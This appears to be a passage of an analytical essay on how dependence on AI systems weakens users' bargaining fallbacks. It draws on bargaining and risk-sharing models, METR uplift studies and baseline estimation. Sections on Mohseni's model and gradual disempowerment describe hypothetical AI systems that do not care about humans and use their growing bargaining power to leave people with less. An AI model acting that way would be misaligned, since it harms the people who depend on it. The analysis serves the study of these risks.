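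The comparison with territory is loose in three ways. Land that one state loses goes to the other, but nobody gains the skill that A loses, and B benefits only because A bargains from a weaker position. In Fearon's model, the balance of power changes only if the division does, but A's radiologists lose practice by using the system even if the split never changes, so holding the clinics' shares constant would not preserve their fallbacks. Finally, a defeated state is gone, while a clinic that leaves can rebuild its department and may come back.

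The point about jumps applies better here. Skill fades gradually, which favours a long series of small concessions. But closing a department, or losing the last independent firm that reads X-rays, can cut a fallback from 44 to 10 in one step. A clinic that sees such a step coming has reason to stop before it, even if continuing would raise the total available for the clinics to share.

### Refusing a choice that would benefit both

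Families face this problem without any threat of violence. In *Efficiency in Marriage*, Shelly Lundberg and Robert Pollak (2003) consider two-career couples deciding where to live. A move can raise a couple's joint income but leave one spouse with worse prospects if the marriage ends. If that spouse expects the other to use this weaker position against her in later bargaining, she may refuse to move.

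Suppose a couple has 100 a year to share and each spouse would have 40 after a divorce, so the Nash solution gives them 50 each. A job for him in another city would raise the total to 110. It would also raise his fallback to 50 and cut hers to 15, because she would have to leave a good job. The Nash solution would then give her 37.5 and him 72.5. She therefore refuses to move, and the couple loses the extra 10 a year. If he could make a binding promise to give her 52, both would gain from moving, but spouses can seldom make enforceable promises about how they will share income.

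With the same numbers, each spouse would get 55 after the move under the outside option principle, because neither could do better by divorcing. She would then agree to go. How much people should fear a weaker fallback depends on how they will bargain, which they may not know when they have to choose.

Kaushik Basu (2006), in *Gender and Say*, adds that a woman's influence at home may depend on what she actually earns as well as what she could earn. If so, a couple's decision about who takes paid work changes who has more say in the next decision. Two households with the same opportunities can then settle into different patterns, with the woman having both paid work and influence in one and neither in the other.

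A clinic that looks ahead may likewise refuse to join a shared system. If A expects to end up with 33, it will prefer the 44 it could earn by staying out. The clinics then make 88 together instead of 100. A guarantee that protected A's later position could therefore also benefit B and the provider, because without it A might never join.

### When humanity is the weaker party

Mohseni also uses the model of humanity and AI systems described earlier to ask when exchange alone can keep humans better off than they would be without AI, assuming the AI systems care nothing for them.

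Let θ be the fraction of its output that the AI side could produce without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. If it loses human cooperation it loses 1 − θ of its output, so it will give up at most that share of resources to keep it. Let x_h be the share that humans need to be as well off as they were before AI, and x̄ the share that keeps them able to contribute. A deal can leave both sides better off than without each other only if

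θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

In one of Mohseni's examples, AI triples the productivity of resources that humans hold, so humans need a third of all resources to match their earlier position. Exchange can benefit them only while the AI side would lose more than a third of its output without human help. The AI's overall capability isn't part of this condition, because a more capable AI produces more both with that help and without it.

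Even when such a deal exists, the parties may not reach it. Across more than 16,000 combinations of assumptions that Mohseni computed, a deal that benefited both sides existed in 62%, but the parties reached one in only 37% when the AI side bargained without concern for humans. These percentages depend on the ranges of values Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities of real outcomes. The gap between them comes from the AI's bargaining power. In an extreme case, humans might get only half of their pre-AI payoff from an AI that could produce nothing without them, if a failed bargain would also leave them with half.

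Humans may also have leverage because they could harm the AI side if bargaining failed. The harm has to be large relative to what AI can produce to give them much leverage, so a fixed ability to cause damage matters less as AI output grows. Each group's leverage also depends on how easily the AI side can replace it. If several identical groups can supply what the AI side needs, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff. But a small group that controlled the supply of computer chips could keep its bargaining power long after everyone else had lost theirs.

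The commitment problem arises because humans may be able to stop the transition while they are still strong. In a two-period version of the model, humans can keep the first agreement by halting the development of more independent AI. If they let it continue, the parties bargain again with the AI side in a stronger position. Humans halt whenever they expect the second agreement to give them less than the first. Halting may leave both sides worse off, just as staying put leaves the couple worse off.

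A binding promise about the later division would solve the problem. Mohseni argues that such a promise is most likely to work if the parties make it while humans still have leverage, because a later one would reflect the AI side's greater power. Moderate concern for humans on the AI's part is not a reliable substitute. In a numerical example, halts that hurt both sides occurred in 65% of the possible second periods when the AI had no concern for humans and in 86% when it had considerable concern. The share rose because concern also made the first agreement better and gave humans more to lose. The halts disappeared only when the AI cared about little except human welfare.

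### Reading the loss as atrophy

Humans' losses in this model come from conflict or competition for resources, and Mohseni doesn't model lost skills. Someone could reinterpret the loss as skill atrophy. The disagreement payoff would then be what people could achieve today without AI. The algebra of the bargain would stay the same, but some of the argument would change.

Mohseni accepts that an AI that needs nothing from humans might leave them alone. If it took nothing they had, they would keep their pre-AI baseline, unless they had forgotten how to manage without AI. That atrophy would leave them worse off than before even if AI systems harmed nobody. It could also raise θ, since people with fewer skills have less to offer. But people can relearn skills, which makes this loss easier to reverse than the loss of land or energy.

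Several objections to Mohseni's conclusion depend on whether humans will stay useful. Competition among AI systems for human partners would raise the human share, but never above 1 − θ, the value of what humans contribute. Comparative advantage, the principle that even a less capable partner can be worth trading with, shows that humans may always contribute something, but not that their contribution will be worth as much as they need. Some partnerships between unequal species last, but in those the stronger partner usually still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

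Economic growth might mean that supporting humans takes only a small share of resources, and Mohseni agrees that an AI would then not need to care about them as much. But an AI that didn't care about them at all would still lose something by leaving them any resources. Laws could also protect humans, but someone has to enforce the laws. If another AI system does, the outcome depends on how much that system cares about humans.

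These replies are convincing if AI systems become independent of human work and have goals that more resources would always advance. Mohseni assumes the first condition and makes the strongest claims about alignment only if the second holds. If new tasks for people keep appearing, humans may keep enough leverage to benefit from exchange.

### Losing influence without a bargaining table

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that AI acts as a single party. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need human work and thought to run. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. If AI replaces human work, the systems' dependence on people disappears, and voting and spending have less influence because people have less income to spend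 and governments have less need of their cooperation.

Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and so have less reason to answer to them. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies might be in a similar position. In Mohseni's terms, citizens would have less that the state needed. This could happen without any official wanting it, through steps that each look like an ordinary gain in efficiency.

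The decline can begin before AI takes over any work. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop paying for training in tasks they expect AI to do soon. The resulting skill shortage then makes automation more attractive. Clinic A, for example, might stop training radiologists because it expects better software next year, and its fallback would weaken before the software arrived.

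Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence over what the economy produces, while in the absolute case they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment could fully satisfy a guarantee that people will be no worse off than they were at entry, because the guarantee covers their welfare but not the bargaining power that protects it later. Absolute disempowerment might follow once people no longer have the means to enforce the guarantee.

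People also can't easily protect one source of influence by relying on another. If a state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it makes up for lost wages, but citizens then rely on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Sharma and colleagues point out that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the humans in those teams defer to their AI assistants, work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it.

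Researchers disagree about how far this would go. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Mohseni's model gives one reason to expect interruptions: people who foresee a worse bargain may halt development while they still can. But a halt would only keep AI systems from becoming more independent, and people who had already stopped practising a skill would still have to relearn it.

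## Participation constraints that must hold in every period

The couple, the clinics and the two states in the previous section would all gain from a binding promise about later divisions. When nobody can make one, an agreement lasts only while every party prefers staying to leaving.

Suppose two farmers agree that whoever has the better harvest will help the other, and both expect to gain. A year later, one has a full barn and the other has nothing. If a court will enforce the agreement, the farmers only need to have wanted it at the start. But if the farmer with the full barn can refuse, he must also want to keep it after the harvest, when that means giving grain away.

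*Endogenous Information Design and Informational Evolution in Dynamic Economic Systems* (2026) states that, in general, a contract with full commitment has to satisfy the participation constraint only at the start, while one with limited commitment has to satisfy it along the whole path. Users of a shared AI system are often in between. A contract may bind a hospital for three years, but the hospital can leave at renewal, and a state may be able to leave at any time.

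### The model and its updating rule

*Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (Thomas and Worrall, 1988) studies a firm and a worker who can each break their contract at any time and trade at that day's market wage instead. *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1993) considers two people with varying incomes who can help each other. *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) extends the theory to whole villages.

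In these models, the best agreement maximises a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, subject to a constraint for every party at every date:

u(c) + βV ≥ u(y) + βL

Here c is what the party receives this year under the agreement, and y is the income it would keep by refusing to share. V is the value it expects from next year onwards if it stays, L is the value it expects over the same period if it leaves, and β is the discount factor. The left side is the party's continuation value, and the right side is its value of leaving.

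If the parties could commit, their relative weights would never change, because people who dislike risk do best when each receives a steady share of the total. Without commitment, the weights stay fixed until one party would do better by leaving. Its weight then rises just enough to keep it from leaving, and stays there until another constraint binds. In Thomas and Worrall's model, the contract wage stays the same through small changes in the market wage. After a large change, it moves only enough to stop the worker from quitting or the firm from replacing him.

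The new weight lasts because the party stays in the agreement partly for the promise of more in later years. Kocherlakota explains that a party with a good alternative will give up income today in return for such a promise, so the agreement doesn't have to pay it everything at once.

Ligon and colleagues tested the rule on six years of records from three Indian villages, with about 35 households in each. The rule predicted household consumption better than a model of full insurance did, and it fully explained how consumption responded to changes in income. It explained differences between households less well, because wealthier households tended to consume less than it predicted.

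### Two clinics that share good and bad years

One of Kocherlakota's examples fits the two clinics if every income is multiplied by 100. Suppose a coin toss each year decides which clinic earns 100 and which earns nothing. Utility is the square root of income, so 100 gives a utility of 10 and 50 gives about 7.1. The discount factor is one half, so all later years together count as much as the current one.

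On its own, a clinic has a utility of 10 in half of its years and 0 in the others, for an average of 5. Equal sharing would give it 7.07 every year, so both clinics would agree to it before the first coin toss. But a clinic that has just earned 100 can keep the money and leave, which is worth 10 + 5 = 15. Staying is worth only 7.07 + 7.07 = 14.14, so equal sharing breaks down in the first year.

The best split the clinics can sustain gives 64 to the one that earned the 100 and 36 to the other. The clinic with the good year gets a utility of 8 now and an average of 7 afterwards. The total of 15 is just enough to keep it in the arrangement.

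With this utility function, A's weight relative to B's equals the ratio of their utilities. After a good year for A, the ratio is 8/6, or 1.33. It stays there if A has another good year and falls to 6/8, or 0.75, when B has one. Equal sharing would need a ratio of 1 every year, and the clinic with the 100 would always reject equal sharing.

More patient clinics could share more risk. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, showed that sufficiently patient parties end up sharing risk fully. In the clinic example, equal sharing becomes possible once the discount factor reaches about 0.59.

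### When one clinic's alternative wears away

Now suppose A unexpectedly loses the capacity it would need to work alone. If it left, it would earn only 16 in a good year instead of 100, so its average utility after leaving would be 2 instead of 5. In a year when A has 100, leaving would now give it a utility of 10 + 2 = 12. Its constraint is therefore easier to satisfy, and the clinics no longer have to give A 64 in its good years to keep it from leaving.

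B can still get 15 by leaving after a good year. The next time B has a good year, A's share falls, and it doesn't recover when A has a good year, because A would stay anyway. The clinics settle on 43.75 for A and 56.25 for B every year, whichever of them earned the 100. B's utility of 7.5 a year gives it 7.5 + 7.5 = 15, just enough to keep it from leaving.

| | A receives when A earns the 100 | A receives when B earns the 100 | A's average utility | B's average utility |
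|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 100 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Both have good alternatives | 64 | 36 | 7 | 7 |
| A's alternative has worn away | 43.75 | 43.75 | 6.6 | 7.5 |

The clinics now share risk fully, but A is worse off than it was under the old agreement. The participation constraint doesn't prevent this, because it only requires that A do at least as well by staying as by leaving, and what A would get by leaving has fallen. Even if A's alternative became worthless, its constraint would not bind.

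Whether A is "no worse off" depends on when someone checks. Before a coin toss, A expects a utility of 6.6 a year, more than the 5 it had alone. Just after a good year, staying is worth 13.2 to A, but a clinic that had kept its capacity could leave with 15. A guarantee based on A's old alternative would therefore hold at the start but fail in a good year.

A can also lose when B's prospects improve. If B could earn 121 instead of 100 in a good year after leaving, it would need about 60 a year to stay, and A's share would fall from about 44 to 40.

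In larger groups, every party whose constraint does not bind gives up part of its share to keep the others in. With the form of risk aversion that Ligon and colleagues use, these shares all fall by the same proportion. Suppose ten clinics receive 10 each, and one gets an offer so good that it will stay only for 19. The other nine then fall to 9 each. A clinic that later gets a good offer of its own can recover, but one with no alternatives gives up more each time another clinic has to be kept in, and never gets its share back.

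The rule partly protects A, because the clinics keep their existing weights unless someone would otherwise leave. A's share is 43.75 whether its average utility after leaving is 2 or 0. If the clinics instead bargained afresh each year under the Nash solution, every further fall in that utility would reduce A's share.

A dependent party is safer when the other side has to keep its promises. *Optimal risk sharing and borrowing constraints in a continuous-time model* (Grochulski and Zhang, 2011) studies an insurer that cannot leave and a customer that can. The customer's terms improve whenever its income, and with it the value of leaving, reaches a new high, and they do not get worse when its income falls. With a standard form of risk aversion, the customer always consumes a fixed fraction of its highest income so far.

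Under a contract like this, a clinic whose earning power rose from 40 to 44 and then fell to 10 would keep the terms it had at 44. In exchange for these later improvements, it would accept less at the start than it would get if it could also commit to staying. In a later review of labour contracts, Thomas and Worrall report considerable empirical support for models in which only one side is free to leave. An AI provider that can change its prices at each renewal has not made the commitment that these models require of the other side.

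### How a weaker exit can support more sharing

Both clinics could gain if both their alternatives got worse. If the average utility after leaving were 2, a clinic that had just earned 100 would get a total utility of 12 by leaving and 14.1 by staying in an equal split. Equal sharing would then last, so each clinic would have a utility of 7.1 a year instead of 7.

An existing agreement could remain unequal, however. Suppose A had just had a good year and was receiving 64 when both alternatives fell. A would go on receiving 64 every year, even when B earned the 100, because the remaining 36 would give B 6 + 6 = 12, just enough to keep B in the agreement. Two clinics that expect to become dependent therefore have reason to agree on the weights beforehand.

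Parties can also make leaving less attractive without losing any skills. Ligon and colleagues allow for penalties, such as social disapproval, and show that large enough penalties make full insurance possible. In the clinics' original agreement, a penalty worth 0.9 units of utility would be enough to sustain equal sharing, and neither clinic would ever incur it.

Karaivanov (2026), in *Dynamic Risk Sharing with Prepayment*, analyses a version for digital insurance platforms. A customer pays an amount f into a locked account before learning whether this year's income will be high or low. After a low income, the customer gets the money back as part of an insurance payout. After a high income, it covers some or all of the premium. A customer who leaves in a good year loses it, so full insurance is possible if

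u(ȳ) / (1 − β) ≥ u(y_H − f) + βL

where ȳ is average income and y_H is income in a good year. The left side is the value of receiving the average income for ever.

In Karaivanov's illustration, income is 1 or 2 with equal probability and the discount factor is 0.95. Without prepayment, full insurance is worth 26.625 to the customer, while leaving after a good year is worth 26.638. A prepayment of about 0.018, less than 1% of a good year's income, closes that gap.

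Savings can have the same effect if people lose them by leaving. Ábrahám and Laczó (2014), in *Efficient Risk Sharing with Limited Commitment and Storage*, compare a common fund, which people lose if they leave, with private savings, which they can keep. A larger common fund makes leaving less attractive and so supports more sharing. Private savings make it easier to manage alone, which makes leaving more attractive and reduces sharing.

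Access to both private savings and a common fund can make the parties better or worse off. In a numerical example based on incomes in Indian villages, with a discount factor of 0.85, it improves welfare in the long run if savings earn more than 7% a year. The gain is worth up to about 4.3% of consumption. But the parties have to consume less while they build up the fund, and once Ábrahám and Laczó include this period of lower consumption, access to savings lowers welfare at every rate of return. If the parties can save privately anyway, adding a common fund always helps.

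A jointly owned archive of labelled X-rays would work like the common fund if a clinic lost access to it by leaving. A clinic's own radiologists are more like private savings. B could use this comparison to argue that both clinics would share more if neither kept its own radiology department.

That argument works only if a clinic gets something in return for giving up its alternative. Karaivanov's insurer keeps its promises and expects to break even on the contract, so the customer gets the benefit of better insurance. A clinic whose skills fade through disuse may get nothing in return. Prepayment also fails when the insurer can't observe income, because a customer can stay and falsely claim to have had a bad year, and the locked money doesn't make that less tempting.

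The clinics must also be able to share the gain after one of them has become dependent. When only A's alternative eroded, their combined average utility rose from 14 to 14.1, but A's fell from 7 to 6.6. To restore A's utility to 7, B would have to give A 49 every year and keep 51. Staying would then be worth 14.3 to B, but leaving after a good year would still be worth 15, so B would abandon this split after the first good year.

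A should therefore ask for compensation before it gives up its alternative. Or B could make its promise credible by putting up something it would lose by leaving, such as a deposit worth at least 0.72 units of utility.

### When beliefs shift a shared agent's priorities

A shared agent's priorities can also shift when nobody can leave. Critch and Russell prove that if two principals have different beliefs, a Pareto-optimal agent must generally change how much weight it gives each of them as it learns about the world. At each step, it multiplies each principal's original weight by the probability that principal's beliefs assigned to the agent's observations so far, given its actions. It also uses each principal's own beliefs to judge what is good for that principal.

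Suppose the robot in the cake example starts with a weight of one half each on Alice and Bob. Alice thought the cake was 90% likely to be red, and Bob thought 10%. If it is red, her weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and his becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so Alice has 90% of the total. Giving her the whole cake yields a utility of 30 for her and 0 for Bob, while splitting it yields 20 for each. The robot therefore gives her the whole cake, as it would whenever her share of the weight is above two thirds.

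No robot with fixed weights can give Alice and Bob the 27 they each expect from this policy. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always cuts the cake in half. Above two thirds it always gives her everything, and below one third it always gives Bob everything. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, their weights would never change.

In the limited-commitment models, by contrast, weight moves towards a party that would otherwise leave, even if the parties agree on the probabilities. Differences in belief can still have a large effect. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and B gives a probability of 60% to each thing the agent goes on to observe, while A gives it 50%. After ten observations, B's weight is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times A's, although neither clinic's alternatives have changed.

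Critch and Russell add that the principals must remain willing to keep the contract after they learn who was right. Bob may not want to keep it if he gets no cake. Suppose he can leave after seeing a red cake and get something worth 10 to him. The robot can keep him in the contract by tossing a coin to decide between giving Alice the whole cake and cutting it in half. Bob then expects 10 and Alice expects 25.

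If Alice has the same option when the cake is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5 at signing. That is less than 27 but more than the 20 they would each get from always cutting the cake in half. Their alternatives limit how much either can lose by being wrong. A principal whose alternatives have eroded no longer has that limit, and a long run of poor predictions could reduce its weight almost to zero.

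## Estimating what a party would have without the system

The earlier calculations treated the clinics' alternatives as known. Clinic A could earn 10 by leaving and would be earning 44 if it had never joined. In practice someone has to estimate these figures, and each baseline needs different evidence. One is what the party had in the past, one is what it would have now if it had never joined, and one is what it would get by leaving now.

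The estimated value of leaving depends on the period it covers. Suppose A would earn 10 in its first year alone, while it hired and retrained radiologists, and then 24, 38 and 44 in the next three. That makes 116 over four years, or an average of 29 a year. Staying is worth 50 a year before fees, or 200 over four years. A would therefore pay up to 40 to stay if it considered only the first year, but at most 84 in total, or 21 a year, if it considered all four. Estimates of 10 and 29 a year may both be right, because the first covers only the year after leaving and the second allows time to relearn.

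### A trial of work without AI

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that unaided work can be hard to measure. In early 2025, it tested experienced open-source programmers and found that they took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. That August, it began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and it reported the results in February 2026. Developers described each task they planned to do, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. The data cover more than 800 tasks.

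| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers seem to have gained from AI by the second trial, but both of the later confidence intervals include zero. METR also considers the later estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those METR surveyed said they had withheld some tasks from the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI.

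Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to 9 hours each and the other five to 2 hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 55, a saving of 45%. If she submits all five tasks of the first kind to the trial but only one of the second, the measured time falls from 60 hours to 47, a saving of only 22%.

METR therefore thinks that its figures probably understate the speed-up. They would also overstate people's exit baselines, by making people look more capable without AI than they are. The size of the error is unknown, because the 30% to 50% is a share of developers, not of tasks. Developers also chose which tasks to hold back by guessing where AI would help most, and such guesses can be poor. In the first trial, they overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average.

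METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed to the refusals along with dependence on AI. Some developers who turned down unaided work at $50 might have accepted it at $150.

The trial compared people who used AI regularly with the same people doing a single task without it. Even if every developer had submitted every task, this comparison would have estimated roughly what they would have just after leaving the system, not what they would have if they had never joined. One participant likened working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. A developer who had never used AI would still be used to working without it.

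### What METR tried next

Asking people is much cheaper than running a trial. In an early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent estimated a 3x gain in speed from AI, while median estimates of the gain in the value of their work ranged from 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question. METR doubts that the answers are accurate. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how much people had overestimated AI's effect in the past.

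Gains in speed and value can differ because people choose different tasks once they have AI. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four code changes in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI halves the time for a code change, so she now writes four documents and eight code changes a day. Her original workload would take 6 hours with AI instead of 8, a speed gain of 33%. Her new workload would take 12 hours without AI instead of 8, a gain of 50%. If the value of her output is the square root of documents times code changes, it has risen by 41%.

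The estimate of what the engineer would have without AI depends on how the gain is measured. If her output is now worth 100, dividing by the true gain in value gives 71, dividing by the gain on her old tasks gives 75, and dividing by the gain on her new tasks gives 67. A provider that wanted a low baseline could choose the new tasks and defend the choice as technical, since those are the tasks she now does. The gap between the measures widens as AI gets faster at some tasks. In an example where METR assumes that code changes used to take five hours each and AI makes them five times faster, the gain is 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks.

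*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes METR's most recent experiment, a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning AI models run faster. METR randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Because METR set the task, participants could not hold back tasks they disliked. But everyone had AI, so the result helps to show what a user would lose by moving to a weaker system, not what she could do without AI. For clinic A, a similar experiment could help to estimate the 38 it would earn with a rival system, but not the 10 it would earn with neither a system nor a department.

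### Records and comparison groups

A clinic can preserve better evidence of its entry baseline by recording more than its income when it joins. It could test its radiologists on a fixed set of X-rays, time them, and keep independent firms' price quotes for the same work. Without such records, clinic A could later show that it earned 40 but not how accurate its readings were. Even with them, it couldn't show what would have happened afterwards without the system, and an old test may leave out work that didn't exist at the time.

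The online essay *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a fixed reference point for programming. Experts would estimate how long each task would have taken a person without AI in 2022, and researchers would time people doing the same task with the latest AI. The essay estimates that a basic JavaScript interpreter, for example, would have taken 80 hours. With this method, nobody has to do the task unaided, but the unaided time is estimated rather than measured. The method also leaves out whatever programmers would have learned since 2022 without AI.

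The most reliable way to estimate the never-joined baseline is to compare clinics that join with a holdout group, chosen at random from clinics that agree to wait. Random choice makes the two groups similar, and a wait of several years would show the effects of lost practice as well as the immediate benefit. METR considered assigning whole developers, instead of single tasks, to work with or without AI. This would stop developers from picking tasks to suit themselves, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and the experiment would be worse at detecting small effects.

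The size of the holdout group also affects the estimate. In an earlier example, ten clinics shared the 200 a year that an independent firm of radiologists cost to run. If five of them wait to join the system, each of the five pays 40. A clinic that stayed out alone would have to pay the whole 200 or do without the firm. A large holdout group keeps alternatives available, so it can make staying out look better than it would have been for a single clinic.

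When nobody has set up a holdout group, researchers can build a synthetic control, a weighted average of non-members chosen to match the member's past. Suppose A was earning 40 when it joined, while clinics C and D, which never joined, were earning 30 and 50. Weighting C and D equally matches A's 40. Three years later C and D earn 35 and 53, so the estimate of A's never-joined baseline is 44. A real study would match several years of earnings, because many mixtures could match a single year by luck. The method also assumes that, apart from A joining, nothing since then has affected only one of the three clinics. If D's main competitor had closed, for example, the estimate would be too high.

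### Taking the system away

Researchers can also pay people to stop using a product. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Compared with people who kept their accounts, this group knew less about the news, reported being somewhat happier, and used Facebook less even after the payments stopped. A temporary withdrawal used to measure what people want can therefore also change it.

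The experiment left out people who wanted $102 or more to give up Facebook, who may have been the most dependent on it. The participants' friends also stayed on Facebook, so the results only describe what happens when someone leaves by themselves. A paid trial of work without AI would have the same limits. In METR's survey, the median worker said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR calls this weak evidence, partly because employers get much of the benefit from the tools, and suggests actually taking away some respondents' access for a month. That would give a good estimate of the first month without the tools, at least for people willing to risk losing access.

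When a government blocks an AI system, it can unintentionally create an experiment in how people do without it. On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then allowed it back late that month. Economists used public records from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere, and their results conflict.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that after Italy blocked ChatGPT, Italian GitHub users who listed a company or other organisation became about 50% less likely to release new software in the first two working days, then recovered. Broader measures of their output showed no significant change. The larger paper that replaced this one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), followed more than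 36,000 users for four working days before the block and four after it. Less experienced Italian users became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days. Experienced Italian users showed no overall change, though they did slightly less routine work. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that productivity in a matched sample of developers fell by 6.4% during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards.

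These studies differ in their samples, measures of output and the days they cover, so the block's effect on programmers in general remains uncertain. Even a precise estimate would be a poor guide to dependence, because Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Bard, and could reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper compared Italy with a synthetic control made from other EU countries and found that use of tools for getting round the block rose significantly. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so few programmers could have lost much skill by relying on it, and no company had had time to close a department because of it.

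Service outages are usually even shorter. If the clinics' system fails for an afternoon, A might put off routine scans until the next day and lose almost nothing over the week. If several emergency patients arrive that afternoon, it might lose more in a few hours than in a normal month without the system. A couldn't infer from either result what it could earn after a year of rebuilding.

A short withdrawal of the system measures disruption, because the user doesn't regain what it would have had without the system. If clinic A had never joined, it would still have its radiologists, procedures and suppliers. It has none of these on the day it loses access, so its earnings fall by more than it gained by joining.

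### When nearly everyone has joined

The Italian studies used programmers in countries such as Austria and France, who still had ChatGPT, as a comparison group. Researchers can study the effect of losing a system this way even after everyone has joined, because they only need to compare people who lose it with people who keep it. To estimate the never-joined baseline, they need people who stayed out, and each new member leaves fewer of them. As dependence spreads, the exit baseline may become the only one researchers can still measure. A provider could then cite this as a reason to use it, but ease of measurement has no bearing on whether it is the right baseline.

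The last non-members are also likely to be unusual. A clinic that stayed out because it has exceptionally good radiologists would have earnings that make A's never-joined baseline look too high, while one that couldn't afford to join would make it look too low. Matching on past earnings helps only if the reason for staying out had already affected those earnings. METR's trial had a similar problem on a smaller scale, since the developers who remained willing to work without AI were probably those who expected to lose the least by doing so.

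Non-members' earnings also depend on whether other clinics use the system. For instance, C loses patients if B uses it to offer faster appointments. An estimate of what A would earn if it had never joined should include this kind of loss, just as it should include the effect of the independent radiologists' firm closing. But C's earnings therefore can't be used to estimate how the clinics would be doing if nobody had built the system.

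The evidence also becomes more expensive to collect over time. METR expects that future trials may cost more because the extra effort of working without AI will keep growing. A group of clinics could set up a holdout cheaply in the first year, when most of them can still do the work without the system.

### Forecasts by people who profit from them

Forest-carbon credits show what can happen when sellers estimate the alternative to their own product. A project that protects a forest earns credits according to

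credits = forecast emissions without the project − emissions with it

Satellites can help measure how much forest is lost, but nobody can observe how much would have been lost without the project, so that figure has to be forecast. The project's developer has a reason to forecast a large loss. If the forecast is 100 hectares and 60 are lost, the project gets credit for saving 40. But if only 65 would have been lost without the project, 35 of those 40 hectares were never at risk.

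Thales West and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation*, checked the deforestation forecasts of 26 projects in six countries against synthetic controls built from similar unprotected areas. Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. Eighteen had published enough information to calculate how many credits they expected to produce by 2020, a total of 89 million. West and colleagues estimated that about 5.4 million of these, or 6%, corresponded to real reductions in emissions.

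Verra, which certifies many such projects, disputed the study's methods, including its choice of comparison areas. The gap also doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Developers followed approved rules that often based forecasts on past deforestation, and deforestation may simply have slowed. But the rules let developers choose among methods and reference areas, and choices that predicted more deforestation earned them more credits.

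An AI provider would also gain from a pessimistic estimate. If it has promised to leave A with at least its never-joined baseline, it can charge at most 50 minus that baseline. The true figure of 44 allows a fee of 6, while an estimate of 30 would allow 20. A would gain from the opposite error, since a claim of 48 would cut the fee to 2. Bargaining cannot be relied on to reveal a fallback that only the party itself knows. In *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, van Damme and Lang (2024) prove that when two parties with privately known fallbacks divide a fixed sum, a rule that always reaches an efficient agreement cannot generally make their expected shares depend on those fallbacks.

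### Who should make the estimate

An outside estimator has no stake in the fee but may need the provider's data. METR worked under such an arrangement on a related problem, estimating how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, which both builds and uses AI. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the work in 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

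Readers can check only part of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Clinics could ask for the same right, so that they would at least know how much of an estimate they had to take on trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal that Congress use its legal powers to obtain the evidence from Anthropic.

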